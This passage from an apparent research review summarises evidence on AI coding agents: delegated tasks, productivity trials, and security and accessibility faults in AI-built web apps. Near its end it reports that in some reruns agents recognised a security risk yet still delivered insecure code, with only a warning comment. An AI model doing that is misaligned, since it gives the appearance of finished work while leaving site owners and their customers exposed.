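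Anthropic and JetBrains counted different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict the fall in bug-fixing on Claude Code. If a developer asks for a booking form and then sends five messages about faults in it, Anthropic would probably record one session of building, while JetBrains would record one new feature and five bug fixes.

*SWE-chat* (2026) is a collection of real coding-agent sessions from open-source developers. Their most common specific request was to understand existing code, at 18.2%, followed by operations in Git, which stores successive versions of a project, at 12.6%, and creating code and debugging, at 12.1% each. Almost a third of requests fell into a catch-all "other" group. Slinko and colleagues applied their own classification method to *SWE-chat* and two other public collections, got a visibly different mix each time, and concluded that no single distribution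 is typical.

### Why a share of use is not a share of jobs

Most people had not chosen to use agents by mid-2026. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users and 17.3% of those in organisations had used Codex in the previous 28 days. If others adopt agents, they may use them differently from this minority.

A task's share of AI use also doesn't show how much of that task people still do without AI, which would matter most for jobs. Suppose a company has 100 styling jobs and 10 database jobs in a month, and its developers give AI 50 of the styling jobs and all 10 database jobs. Styling would make up 83% of the company's AI use, but AI would have completely taken over only the database work. The 59% share for web languages has the same limitation.

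The number of sessions spent on a task can rise even as its share falls. Bug-fixing fell from 33% to 19% of Claude Code sessions, but if total sessions grew by about 74% over those months, the number of bug-fixing sessions did not fall. That much growth is plausible, since Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

Heavy use of AI for a task does not show that anyone lost work. A restaurant owner who uses AI to make a booking page may never have intended to pay for one, and a developer who uses an agent to build three versions of a menu may have built only one before. Whether developers finish the same work sooner has to be measured separately.

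Much of what agents write does not last, either. According to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), only 44% of the agent-written code in the *SWE-chat* sessions survived into the final saved changes. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often projects accepted agents' pull requests, which are proposed code changes that somebody reviews before they join the main program. Acceptance rates were 84.0% for routine chores, 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for new features and 55.4% for performance improvements, though reviewers may be less strict about documentation. *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026) found that open-source Android projects accepted 88% of agents' interface changes and 75% of their bug fixes, while on iOS the rates hardly differed by type of change. So on Android, at least, agents' interface work is accepted at least as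 often as most of their other work. These rates don't measure how often developers give interface work to agents.

### From most to least delegated

The ordering below combines how often people give a task to AI with how many of the decisions they hand over.

| Place | Task | What the place rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writing new code to somebody's instructions, including pages and components | Measured: 25% of Claude Code sessions, and AI made about 80% of execution decisions |
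| 2 (tied) | Fixing faults | Measured: 25.9% of JetBrains messages, but down to 19% of Claude Code sessions |
| 2 (tied) | Deploying, configuring and running software | Measured: up to 21% of Claude Code sessions, and the largest use of Codex by tokens at most levels of seniority |
| 4 | Explaining existing code | Measured, but the place varies: 18.2% in *SWE-chat*, 6.1% in long JetBrains sessions |
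| 5 | Writing tests and restructuring code | Measured: small shares in both Claude Code and *SWE-chat* |
| 6 | Deciding what to build | Measured: people made about 70% of planning decisions |
| 7 | Trying the result on real phones, with a screen reader or with customers | Inferred |

The top three tasks rank close together, and bug-fixing would come first if JetBrains' figures were the only ones used. The evidence that all three rank above deciding what to build is much stronger.

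The measurements cover front-end work only as part of the first row, through the interface shares from 2025, so the order of tasks within front-end work is inferred. Styling and ordinary components probably go to AI before the rules behind a form, because people can judge them by eye and because Tran and colleagues traced few failed tests to display and navigation. The last row is also inferred, because usage records contain only requests to AI. They don't include a developer trying the booking form with a screen reader without asking an agent to do it.

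## How much faster developers work with AI

Researchers compare developers who use AI with developers who don't, or with the same developers before they had it. Since 2023, their results have ranged from a 56% speed-up to a 19% slowdown, mostly because the studies differed in the tools used, the age of the code and what was counted. The two largest recent studies estimate that code changes per developer rose between 1.5 and 2.5 times, but one of them found that released software rose only about 30%. Neither measures front-end work separately.

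### Trials of early coding assistants

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked developers to write an HTTP server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. The group with an early version of GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster than the group without it. Front-end developers also use JavaScript, but this was back-end work, because an HTTP server is a program that receives requests from browsers and sends back pages. Two of the four researchers worked at GitHub, which sells Copilot, and a third worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

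*How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomised trial inside a company, found a smaller gain, with developers who used AI working about 21% faster than those who did not. Developers who spent more hours a day coding seemed to gain more, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Both trials timed people on tasks that the researchers had set, whereas *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary work. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company gave a random subset of their developers access to an AI assistant that completes code. Across the three experiments, which covered 4,867 developers, access raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

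A percentage rise in completed tasks can't be compared directly with a percentage cut in time, because a developer who needs 20% less time per task can finish 25% more tasks in the same hours. Even allowing for this, a 26% rise in tasks is much smaller than Peng and colleagues' result would suggest, probably because real work includes much besides typing code.

### The trial that found a slowdown

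In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) objected to both kinds of evidence. A very basic HTTP server is unlike most real work and resembles a lot of the code that models learn from. Developers with AI may also complete more tasks only because they split the same work into smaller pieces. The researchers, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, therefore fixed the tasks in advance and measured how long they took.

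In a randomized trial, 16 experienced developers earned $150 an hour working on open-source projects that they knew well and had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes. Each developer listed real bugs and feature requests and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When allowed AI, the developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in the first half of 2025.

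In one study, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists forecasting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The trial was small, and the confidence interval for the increase in task time ran from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings, and found evidence that five contributed. Many of these were specific to the setting. A developer who has worked on a program for five years may already know which line to change, and may take longer to explain the problem to an AI tool than to fix it. The gap between how fast developers think they work and their measured speed probably exists in other settings too, so surveys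 in which developers rate their own speed may be unreliable.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) reported that AI now cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, so both intervals include no change.

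METR regards these numbers as unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because a coin flip might require them to do those tasks without AI. One admitted avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

A trial can miss a large gain if developers leave out the tasks that AI would speed up most. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up, and two 20-hour tasks that it would cut to two hours each. The whole list takes 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the trial records no gain.

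METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably drove away some developers. Some ran an agent on one task while working on another, and could not say how long either had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the measured speed-up is probably a lower bound, and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. The 19% slowdown is therefore best read as a result about early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their code extremely well.

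### What developers believe about their speed

Because experiments had become harder to run, METR tried simpler methods. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its own technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. By this estimate, the work would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. METR treats this range as a soft upper bound and considers the true gain substantially lower.

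METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable AI had made their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times.

The time AI saves can differ from the value it adds because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a developer might use an agent to add an animated table plan to a restaurant's website because it takes only an afternoon. The work would have taken three days by hand, but the restaurant may gain very little from it.

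Even the lower figures may be too high. The respondents estimated their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown among a different group of people over a period that included that month. METR's own staff, who know about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and keen users of AI may have been more likely to reply.

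Company records don't rely on developers' estimates of their own speed, but the amount of code they count may not reflect its value. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that a researcher's total output more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion, and the condition is doubtful because agents tend to write more lines for the same job.

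### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses emailed its development staff, asking them to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month, and it gave developers AI tools with no spending limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

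The company doubled the number of pull requests per active developer, but only in the tenth month. The monthly average rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Output rose by about the same factor among the 246 developers who were active in both periods, so staff changes do not explain the increase.

To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use Cursor or Claude Code, and adjusted for the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. If a new user goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while the coworkers go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.25 (30 divided by 24), not 1.5. By this method, starting to use AI raised output by about 12%. The gain grew as developers used the tools more, reaching 46% at the level of use in April 2026.

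The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, when output rose for everyone at once. AI may have caused some of that rise too, through better models or AI tools missing from the logs, but comparing colleagues cannot detect an effect they all share. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5, if none of the shared rise came from AI, and 2.09, if all of it did. Even the lower figure depends on the method, since measuring the gain as a single average step gave estimates from 14% to 42% across statistical techniques. The techniques that gave the smallest figures probably understate an effect that grows with use.

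Gains also varied widely between people. Nine months after starting to use AI, the heaviest quarter of users produced about three times as much as before, average users produced 5% to 26% more, and light users produced no more. Productive people may use AI more, so these figures don't show that light users would triple their output by using it heavily.

When a company announces a target, its staff may find ways to meet it without doing more work. He and his colleagues checked for this in several ways. If developers had been splitting their work, pull requests would have shrunk, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Pull requests for new features and bug fixes rose faster than the rest. Developers worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. These checks don't show that the extra code was useful, since AI may use more lines to do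 the same thing.

Code review came under strain. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because more people were opening them, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company coped mostly by using AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from 19% to 84% of pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. If the author of such a change hasn't read it and no other person reviews it, the company is vibe coding in the narrow sense.

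Pull requests with the AI label took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, though that is a crude measure of quality.

The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. He and colleagues consider the company close to a best case because it had unlimited budgets and many new projects. They also cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers by Heilman and colleagues, which found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when an engineer used AI most heavily.

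### Between written code and released software

A pull request is only a step toward the finished software that customers use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers the whole process, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, and Microsoft's private records of when people started using Copilot. The study matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. A comparison with developers working at the same time would have been misleading, because many of them may have been using AI without leaving any trace.

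The tools fall into three generations. Autocomplete arrived in 2022. Two kinds of agents followed in 2025, first those that edit files while the developer watches, such as Claude Code, and then those that work alone and return a finished pull request, such as OpenAI's Codex. The table shows the rise in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a numbered version that the project publishes.

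| Output | Autocomplete alone | All three generations together |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | about +290% |
| Commits | +36% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | about +30% |

People often adopt a new tool just when they are getting busy, which could make the tool seem to raise their output more than it does. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. The agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 109%, so busyness can explain only a small part of that increase.

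Gains in code output shrink before release because writing code is only part of the job. Suppose a freelancer needs ten hours to make a restaurant's booking page: five to code and style it, two to agree with the owner what it should do, two to test it on phones and with a screen reader, and one to publish it. If an agent cuts those first five hours to one, the freelancer codes five times as fast but still needs six hours for the whole job. Even if coding took no time, the job would take five hours.

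Demirer and colleagues express this idea as a formula. If G is the gain at one stage, with 1 meaning no change, then the gain at the next stage is

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the weight of what arrives from the previous stage, and the 0.25 is the weight of the person's own effort, which the formula holds fixed. The power of −3 comes from the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more code can make up for a lack of human attention. At an elasticity of 1 or above, enough extra code could make up for any shortage of attention. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity at 0.25, which means extra code mostly can't make up for the shortage.

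Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applied stage by stage, the formula converts this into gains of 1.54 for files (1.51 measured), 1.30 for commits (1.36), 1.19 for pull requests (1.11), 1.13 for projects (1.14) and 1.09 for releases (1.10). The close match is expected, because the researchers chose the formula's two parameters to fit these results. According to the formula, a tool that produced unlimited code and did nothing else would still raise releases by only about 9%, no more than autocomplete achieved in 2022.

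Agents do better than the formula predicts because they also help with later stages, such as preparing commits and pull requests. If future tools take over testing and publishing as well, more of the gain should reach users. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer advises companies to look for where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there.

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the additional software. On Apple's App Store, new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Google's Play Store, which had been shrinking, recovered from 42,000 new apps a month to 60,000. But total use of each month's new releases in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads on the other two, did not rise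 on any of the three stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time and attention for apps than they had before. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also leave out much of what vibe coders make. The study excludes app builders such as Replit and Lovable, as well as companies' internal software, and websites do not appear in app stores. A booking page that a restaurant owner built in Lovable would not affect these figures, even if customers used it every evening.

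### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Tools | Developers and code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Autocomplete | Recruits writing one small new program | 55.8% faster |
| *How much does AI impact development speed?* | AI tools of 2024 or earlier | Employees of one company on a set task | About 21% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete | 4,867 employees doing ordinary work | 26% more tasks |
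| Becker and colleagues | Cursor, early 2025 | 16 veterans of large, mature projects | 19% slower |
| METR | Newer tools, from August 2025 | 57 open-source developers | 18% less time (returning) and 4% less (new), both uncertain |
| He and colleagues | Cursor, then Claude Code, to April 2026 | 802 developers at one company | 1.5 to 2.09 times as many pull requests |
| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete to autonomous agents | Over 100,000 developers on public projects | 180% more commits, 30% more releases |

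The age of the code may explain a good part of the spread. In a review of the evidence, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture that AI speeds up work on new code but helps less with mature code, or even slows people down. They add that no study they reviewed was designed to test this. He and colleagues come closest to testing it. They found that AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could have been due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. METR's second trial doesn't fit the conjecture very well. Its new developers worked on smaller and less mature projects than the returning ones, but their measured gain was smaller, although tasks that people held back could have distorted both numbers.

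Better tools matter too, but the two big studies disagree about how. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks. Their gain held steady through the middle of 2025 and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November, which suggests that better models drove the rise. The study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users over non-users after any release, and it attributes the gains to accumulated use. Its test was weak, though, because only 36 developers in the sample were still working without AI after the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the comparison would miss improvements that reached everyone at once. Models have also improved, with the leading score on Vibe Code Bench up more than 30 points since early 2026, and neither study follows developers' output past April of that year.

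It is unclear how much experience affects the gains from AI. Demirer and colleagues found that agents working alongside developers raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter and 62% among the most active. In absolute terms, the least active gained less than one commit a week on a base of about 0.4, while the most active gained around 13 on a base of about 21. At the company He and colleagues studied, junior, senior and staff engineers gained between 27% and 42%, with no significant difference between levels. Managers gained 86%, apparently because AI let people who had stopped writing code start again. Seniority alone therefore seems a poor explanation for the slowdown that Becker and colleagues measured. Their developers knew particular projects unusually well, and few people know a company's whole codebase in that depth.

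### Speed on interface work

None of these studies gives a separate result for front-end work. Peng and colleagues' task used JavaScript, but developers built a server. The company that He and colleagues studied wrote some of its newer services in TypeScript, but the study doesn't separate interfaces from back-end code. Demirer and colleagues break down their results by tool and developer activity, not by type of software. Their count of releases is also a poor measure of web work, because changes to many websites go live as soon as they are merged, without a numbered release.

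If interface code behaves like other code, a developer who builds new sites for small businesses should see a gain closer to the 44% in new projects, and one who maintains a bank's ten-year-old site should see a gain closer to the 12% in old ones. Both figures may need adjusting for front-end work. Checking may slow it less than other programming, because people can judge a page by eye. An agent can also produce three versions of a booking page for the owner to choose from, which few owners could afford when a developer had to write each by hand.

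However, some of the slowest parts of front-end work happen away from the code. A restaurant owner still has to decide how long a party of six keeps its table, and somebody should try the booking form on an old phone. Deng and colleagues found that AI models are poor at pinpointing visual faults, so a developer who cares how the page looks has to check it after the agent has finished.

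## Faults and upkeep in AI-written interfaces

An AI-built page can look right and still have faults its maker never notices. A booking form might show customers' phone numbers to strangers or prevent blind customers from booking. Its code might be so tangled that the next change breaks something. Researchers and security companies have measured these faults since 2025, but mostly in whole applications, and only some report front-end faults separately.

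### Security

The most thorough audit is *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, which examined 200 published web applications chosen at random from a collection made with Claude Code or Lovable. Each was at least 90% AI-written. Four AI audits of each application produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates and tested whether an attack would work, then two of them checked every remaining case by hand, leaving 1,186 vulnerabilities. The audit found at least one in 182 applications (91%), and the researchers rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity.

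The study didn't compare the applications with human-written ones, so it can't show how many of the same faults a hired developer would have left. Back-end code contained 53% of the faults, front-end code 36%, and configuration files the rest. The most common fault was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't. It affected 64% of the applications, and about three quarters of the cases were in the back-end. Injection faults, in which an attacker types code into a field meant for ordinary text, were split almost evenly between front-end and back-end. On the booking form, somebody could type a script into the "special requests" box, and a poorly written staff page would run it when a waiter opened the booking.

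More than half of the vulnerabilities (55.5%) broke a security rule that the user had never mentioned. For example, a restaurant owner might ask for a booking page without asking that the server check who is requesting the full list of bookings. A smaller group came from work that the agent had put off. In one application, the log-in code contained a note to add password checking later, and until then it let in anybody who typed a registered email address. An owner who tested it with the right password would have seen nothing wrong.

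The share of apps reported as faulty depends on what counts as a fault. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) reports critical flaws in only 173 of the sites (16%), and just over half of its findings were low-severity or informational. Escape's *Methodology* reports more than 2,000 vulnerabilities in 5,600 applications, or about one for every three applications, whereas the other two studies found about six per application. Escape also found more than 400 exposed secrets and 175 cases of exposed personal data, including medical records. Both are security companies with a reason to make the problem look large. For an owner worried about real harm, the 16% of sites with critical flaws is probably a better guide than the 98% with any flaw.

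An application can also leak data without being attacked. In May 2026 the security firm Red Access said it had found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive company data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) confirmed several cases, including a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and a British cabinet supplier's full conversations with customers. Employees had built tools for their own work, and some of the services made new applications public by default. Search engines then listed many of them.

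Replit's chief executive replied that public applications are meant to be accessible and that one click changes the setting. Lovable and Base44 said Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate, and Base44 added that the owners of two of the applications had made them public on purpose. These replies may all be fair, but it is still easy to make an application public by mistake, because it looks the same to its maker whether anyone can open it or only colleagues can.

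### Accessibility

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the usual standard for making websites usable by disabled people, and cover things like the contrast between text and background and the labels on form fields. Microsoft's *a11y llm eval report* ("a11y" is short for accessibility) measures how well models follow the guidelines without being told to. Eight models produced 1,280 pages from 32 prompts, and 12% of the pages passed the automatic checks. The best model, GPT-5.4 Mini, passed 25% of the time. On the hardest prompt, a dark-coloured shopping page in React, no page passed, and the average page had more than 15 failures.

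The GAAD Foundation, which campaigns for accessible technology, runs the AI Model Accessibility Checker (AIMAC) with the software company ServiceNow. For its January 2026 list, 37 models each built 28 kinds of page without any instructions about accessibility. Low-contrast text made up 83% of the faults, and missing labels on form fields and drop-down menus only 2.5%. Missing labels matter more than their share suggests, because they can stop a blind person from using a form at all, while low-contrast text is hard to read. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview left 29 form controls unlabelled across its 28 pages. On the booking form, a customer using a screen reader would hear that there is a box to fill in, but not whether it is for the date or the phone number.

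Websites built by people are a poor standard for judging AI-written pages. The accessibility organisation WebAIM tests the home pages of the top million sites every year. In 2026 it found accessibility failures on 95.9% of them, with an average of 56.1 errors per page, up 10.1% in a year, according to Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report*. Models learn from pages like these, so they probably reproduce some of the same errors.

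Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* reports that WebAIM named AI-assisted coding and third-party code as likely causes of the rise in errors. The numbers don't strongly support this, because the average home page also had 22.5% more elements than a year earlier, so errors per element fell by about a tenth. WebAIM's *April 2026 Newsletter* (2026) links the results to organisational and social pressures that make accessibility a lower priority, and those would apply whoever wrote the code.

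All of these figures come from automatic checks, which miss many faults. A checker can detect whether a picture has a written description but not whether the description is right. Axess Lab, an accessibility consultancy, examined a site built with Lovable, whose makers had asked the tool to prioritize accessibility. The site scored 100% on Lovable's built-in check, but the screen reader kept reading out the page hidden underneath when a user opened the menu. The true share of AI-written pages that work for everybody is therefore probably below Microsoft's 12%.

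### Complexity and later changes

A restaurant's site needs changing every time the opening hours, menu or deposit rules change, and code that works can still be hard to change. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether AI makes this worse. (The study of the 802-developer company is separate, though its first author is also called He.) The paper matched 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not, and compared how the two groups changed over time.

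In the first month, the projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have and made 55% more commits. After two months, both gains had gone. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely problems, rose by 30% on average and stayed high. SonarQube's complexity score, which estimates how hard code is for a person to follow, rose by 42% and also stayed high. For example, rules about party size, weekends and deposits score worse when they are nested inside one another than when they are written one after another.

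More code brings more warnings, whoever writes it. When He, Miller and colleagues adjusted for project size, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, but it still raised complexity by about 9%. They estimated that complexity slows later work, but it would have had to increase about threefold to cancel the early gain in speed. They suspect the gain disappeared because many developers tried Cursor eagerly, got frustrated and used it less. The gain lasted in months when developers were still adjusting their Cursor settings, but they may simply have been working hardest on the project in those months.

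Just over half of the 806 projects were written mainly in TypeScript or JavaScript, so interfaces are probably well represented, but the study doesn't separate interface code from server code. It also covers only early tools, because its data end in August 2025, before the models that Karpathy credits with making agents work. As He, Miller and colleagues point out, complexity scores were designed for code that people write and may be a poor measure of code that agents produce.

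Hard-to-follow code may matter even if agents do all the upkeep, because agents can fail to update every part of an application that a change affects. The security audit traced 110 vulnerabilities, 9.3% of the total, to changes that an agent had made in one part of an application but not in the others that needed them. In one case the agent added an access check to a new set of functions but left 11 older ones open. An agent that puts a log-in on the restaurant's new staff page might leave the old booking list unprotected in the same way. The difficulty seems to grow with the size of the application, since those with more than 20,000 lines had about 12 vulnerabilities each and those with up to 5,000 lines had about two. The small ones had more vulnerabilities per line, though. Outdated browser code adds to what an agent or a person has to keep consistent.

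### Who checks the code

In a company, other developers normally review a change before it goes live, and AI gives them more to read. Michels and colleagues cite records from development teams whose review time rose by 441%. But at the 802-developer company, AI reviewers took over much of the checking, and people reviewed a smaller share of changes.

Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who have limited time to review submissions. Daniel Stenberg, who created the data-transfer tool curl, ended its rewards for reporting security flaws after six years because AI-generated reports were using up the maintainers' time. The Rust programming language project banned "vibecoded" contributions, and the Linux kernel requires contributors to label work done with AI. But Stenberg has also described skilled people using AI to find deep vulnerabilities that no earlier tool had found.

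The restaurant owner has no reviewer, and some agents leave tasks to users who have never heard of them. One application in the security audit exported database backups that were safe only if its owner kept them out of the public copy of the code. The owner published everything on GitHub, including people's names, email addresses and encoded passwords. A developer would probably have known to exclude the files. The researchers found 72 vulnerabilities of this general type, in which safety depended on a step the agent had left to the user.

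### Newer models and automatic checks

These faults may be temporary, since many came from older models and software can now check for some of them. The 2026 evidence supports automatic checks and explicit instructions more strongly than newer models alone as ways to reduce them.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* tested both. The study took 70 of the vulnerabilities, returned each project to its state before the fault appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again without mentioning security. It did this three times in each of eight set-ups, 1,680 runs in all, using models from the GPT-5.6 family. The table shows how often the same or a similar fault came back in seven of the set-ups.

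| Set-up | Fault came back |
|---|---|
| Middle model (Terra), short request | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (Luna), short request | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (Sol), short request | 26.2% |
| Terra, asked to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Terra, with a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Terra, asked for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Terra, given a detailed technical request | 45.7% |

The middle model did much better than the weakest, but the strongest did no better than the middle one. Models released since then may do better. The 25.7% figure makes the newer models look slightly better than they are. The researchers chose tasks that an agent had already failed, so even the original agent might have avoided some of the faults on a second try. They also counted only the original fault, and the new code may have contained others.

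The wording of the request mattered more than upgrading to the strongest model. Adding a few words about production, which takes no technical knowledge, cut the rate by more than half. Detailed technical instructions nearly doubled it, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgement. A customer who knows a little about programming could therefore end up with a less safe site than a complete beginner.

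In about a fifth of the runs that reproduced a fault, the agent identified the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. A developer reading the change might notice the comment, but someone who judges the page by how it runs may not.

Newer and bigger models do not reliably produce more accessible interfaces. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked last of the 37 models in AIMAC, well behind the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Claude Opus 4.5 produced 810 faults, more than twice the average, and did worse than the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. However, OpenAI's models took the first four places, and GPT-5.2 Codex improved on its predecessor. The organisers think improvements in models' visual design may come at the expense of accessibility unless someone takes care to prevent this.

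Instructions have a far larger effect. Basic accessibility instructions raised the pass rate in Microsoft's test by as much as 48.5 percentage points, and a fuller guide called "Building Accessible UI" raised it by as much as 88.1. Almost all of the guide's gain came on the first attempt, and further revision added only 5.6 points. But the site Axess Lab examined had also passed its automatic check, so a higher pass rate does not replace testing by someone who uses a screen reader.

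Automatic checks would most help owners who don't know what to ask for. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) describes a security scan in Lovable that uses a language model to find problems and can fix them automatically. Live sites still have flaws, however. The scan by Symbiotic Security, published in June 2026, included sites made with Lovable and found a critical flaw in one in six sites across the whole sample. Some of the flawed sites may be older than the built-in scans, and some owners may never have run one.

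### Gaps in the evidence on front-end work

Three literature reviews from 2026 show that little of the research deals specifically with front-end work. The largest, *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), analysed 266 sources, only 76 of them peer-reviewed. Of the 146 that dealt directly with vibe coding, 58 were empirical studies or evaluations of tools. Most of the others were personal accounts or arguments for a position. Sources mention interface work more often than work on data or machine learning, but according to the review, evidence on particular kinds of task is sparse.

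They also rated the evidence for long-term maintenance costs "Weak", because most of the comparable sources report such costs but some report the opposite. The evidence for short-term productivity gains got the same rating for the same reason, so neither enthusiasts nor sceptics have strong evidence for these claims.

*Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) reviews studies that mostly cover narrow tasks, such as describing images or detecting WCAG violations. Few examine ongoing monitoring and repair, which make up most of the work of keeping a site accessible. The review by Michels and colleagues was not designed to be systematic, and the productivity studies it relies on do not isolate interface code. Nobody seems to have compared the hours front-end developers spend maintaining AI-written and hand-written sites, which would be the most useful evidence on whether upkeep can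 replace lost building work.

### Paid work repairing AI output

Freelance platforms report growing demand for people to fix AI-generated work, according to figures they gave to the Guardian, which Search Engine Journal cites in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*. On Freelancer.com, listings for correcting such work rose by 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760. Upwork reported 70% more of these jobs than a year earlier, and Fiverr said that searches for "AI cleanup" had grown more than 20-fold since 2023. The three platforms counted different things, and a listing or a search doesn't show that anyone was paid.

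Little of this growth can be credited to front-end work. Graphic design was the most common category on Freelancer.com, followed by video editing, proofreading and content writing. Al-Sibai, in *Desperate Companies Now Hiring Humans to Fix What AI Botched*, includes code among the things that freelancers repair, but the platforms give no figure for it. Freelancer.com searched for phrases such as "correct AI" and "AI error", which may miss some web work, because a client could easily advertise for someone to fix a website without mentioning that AI built it.

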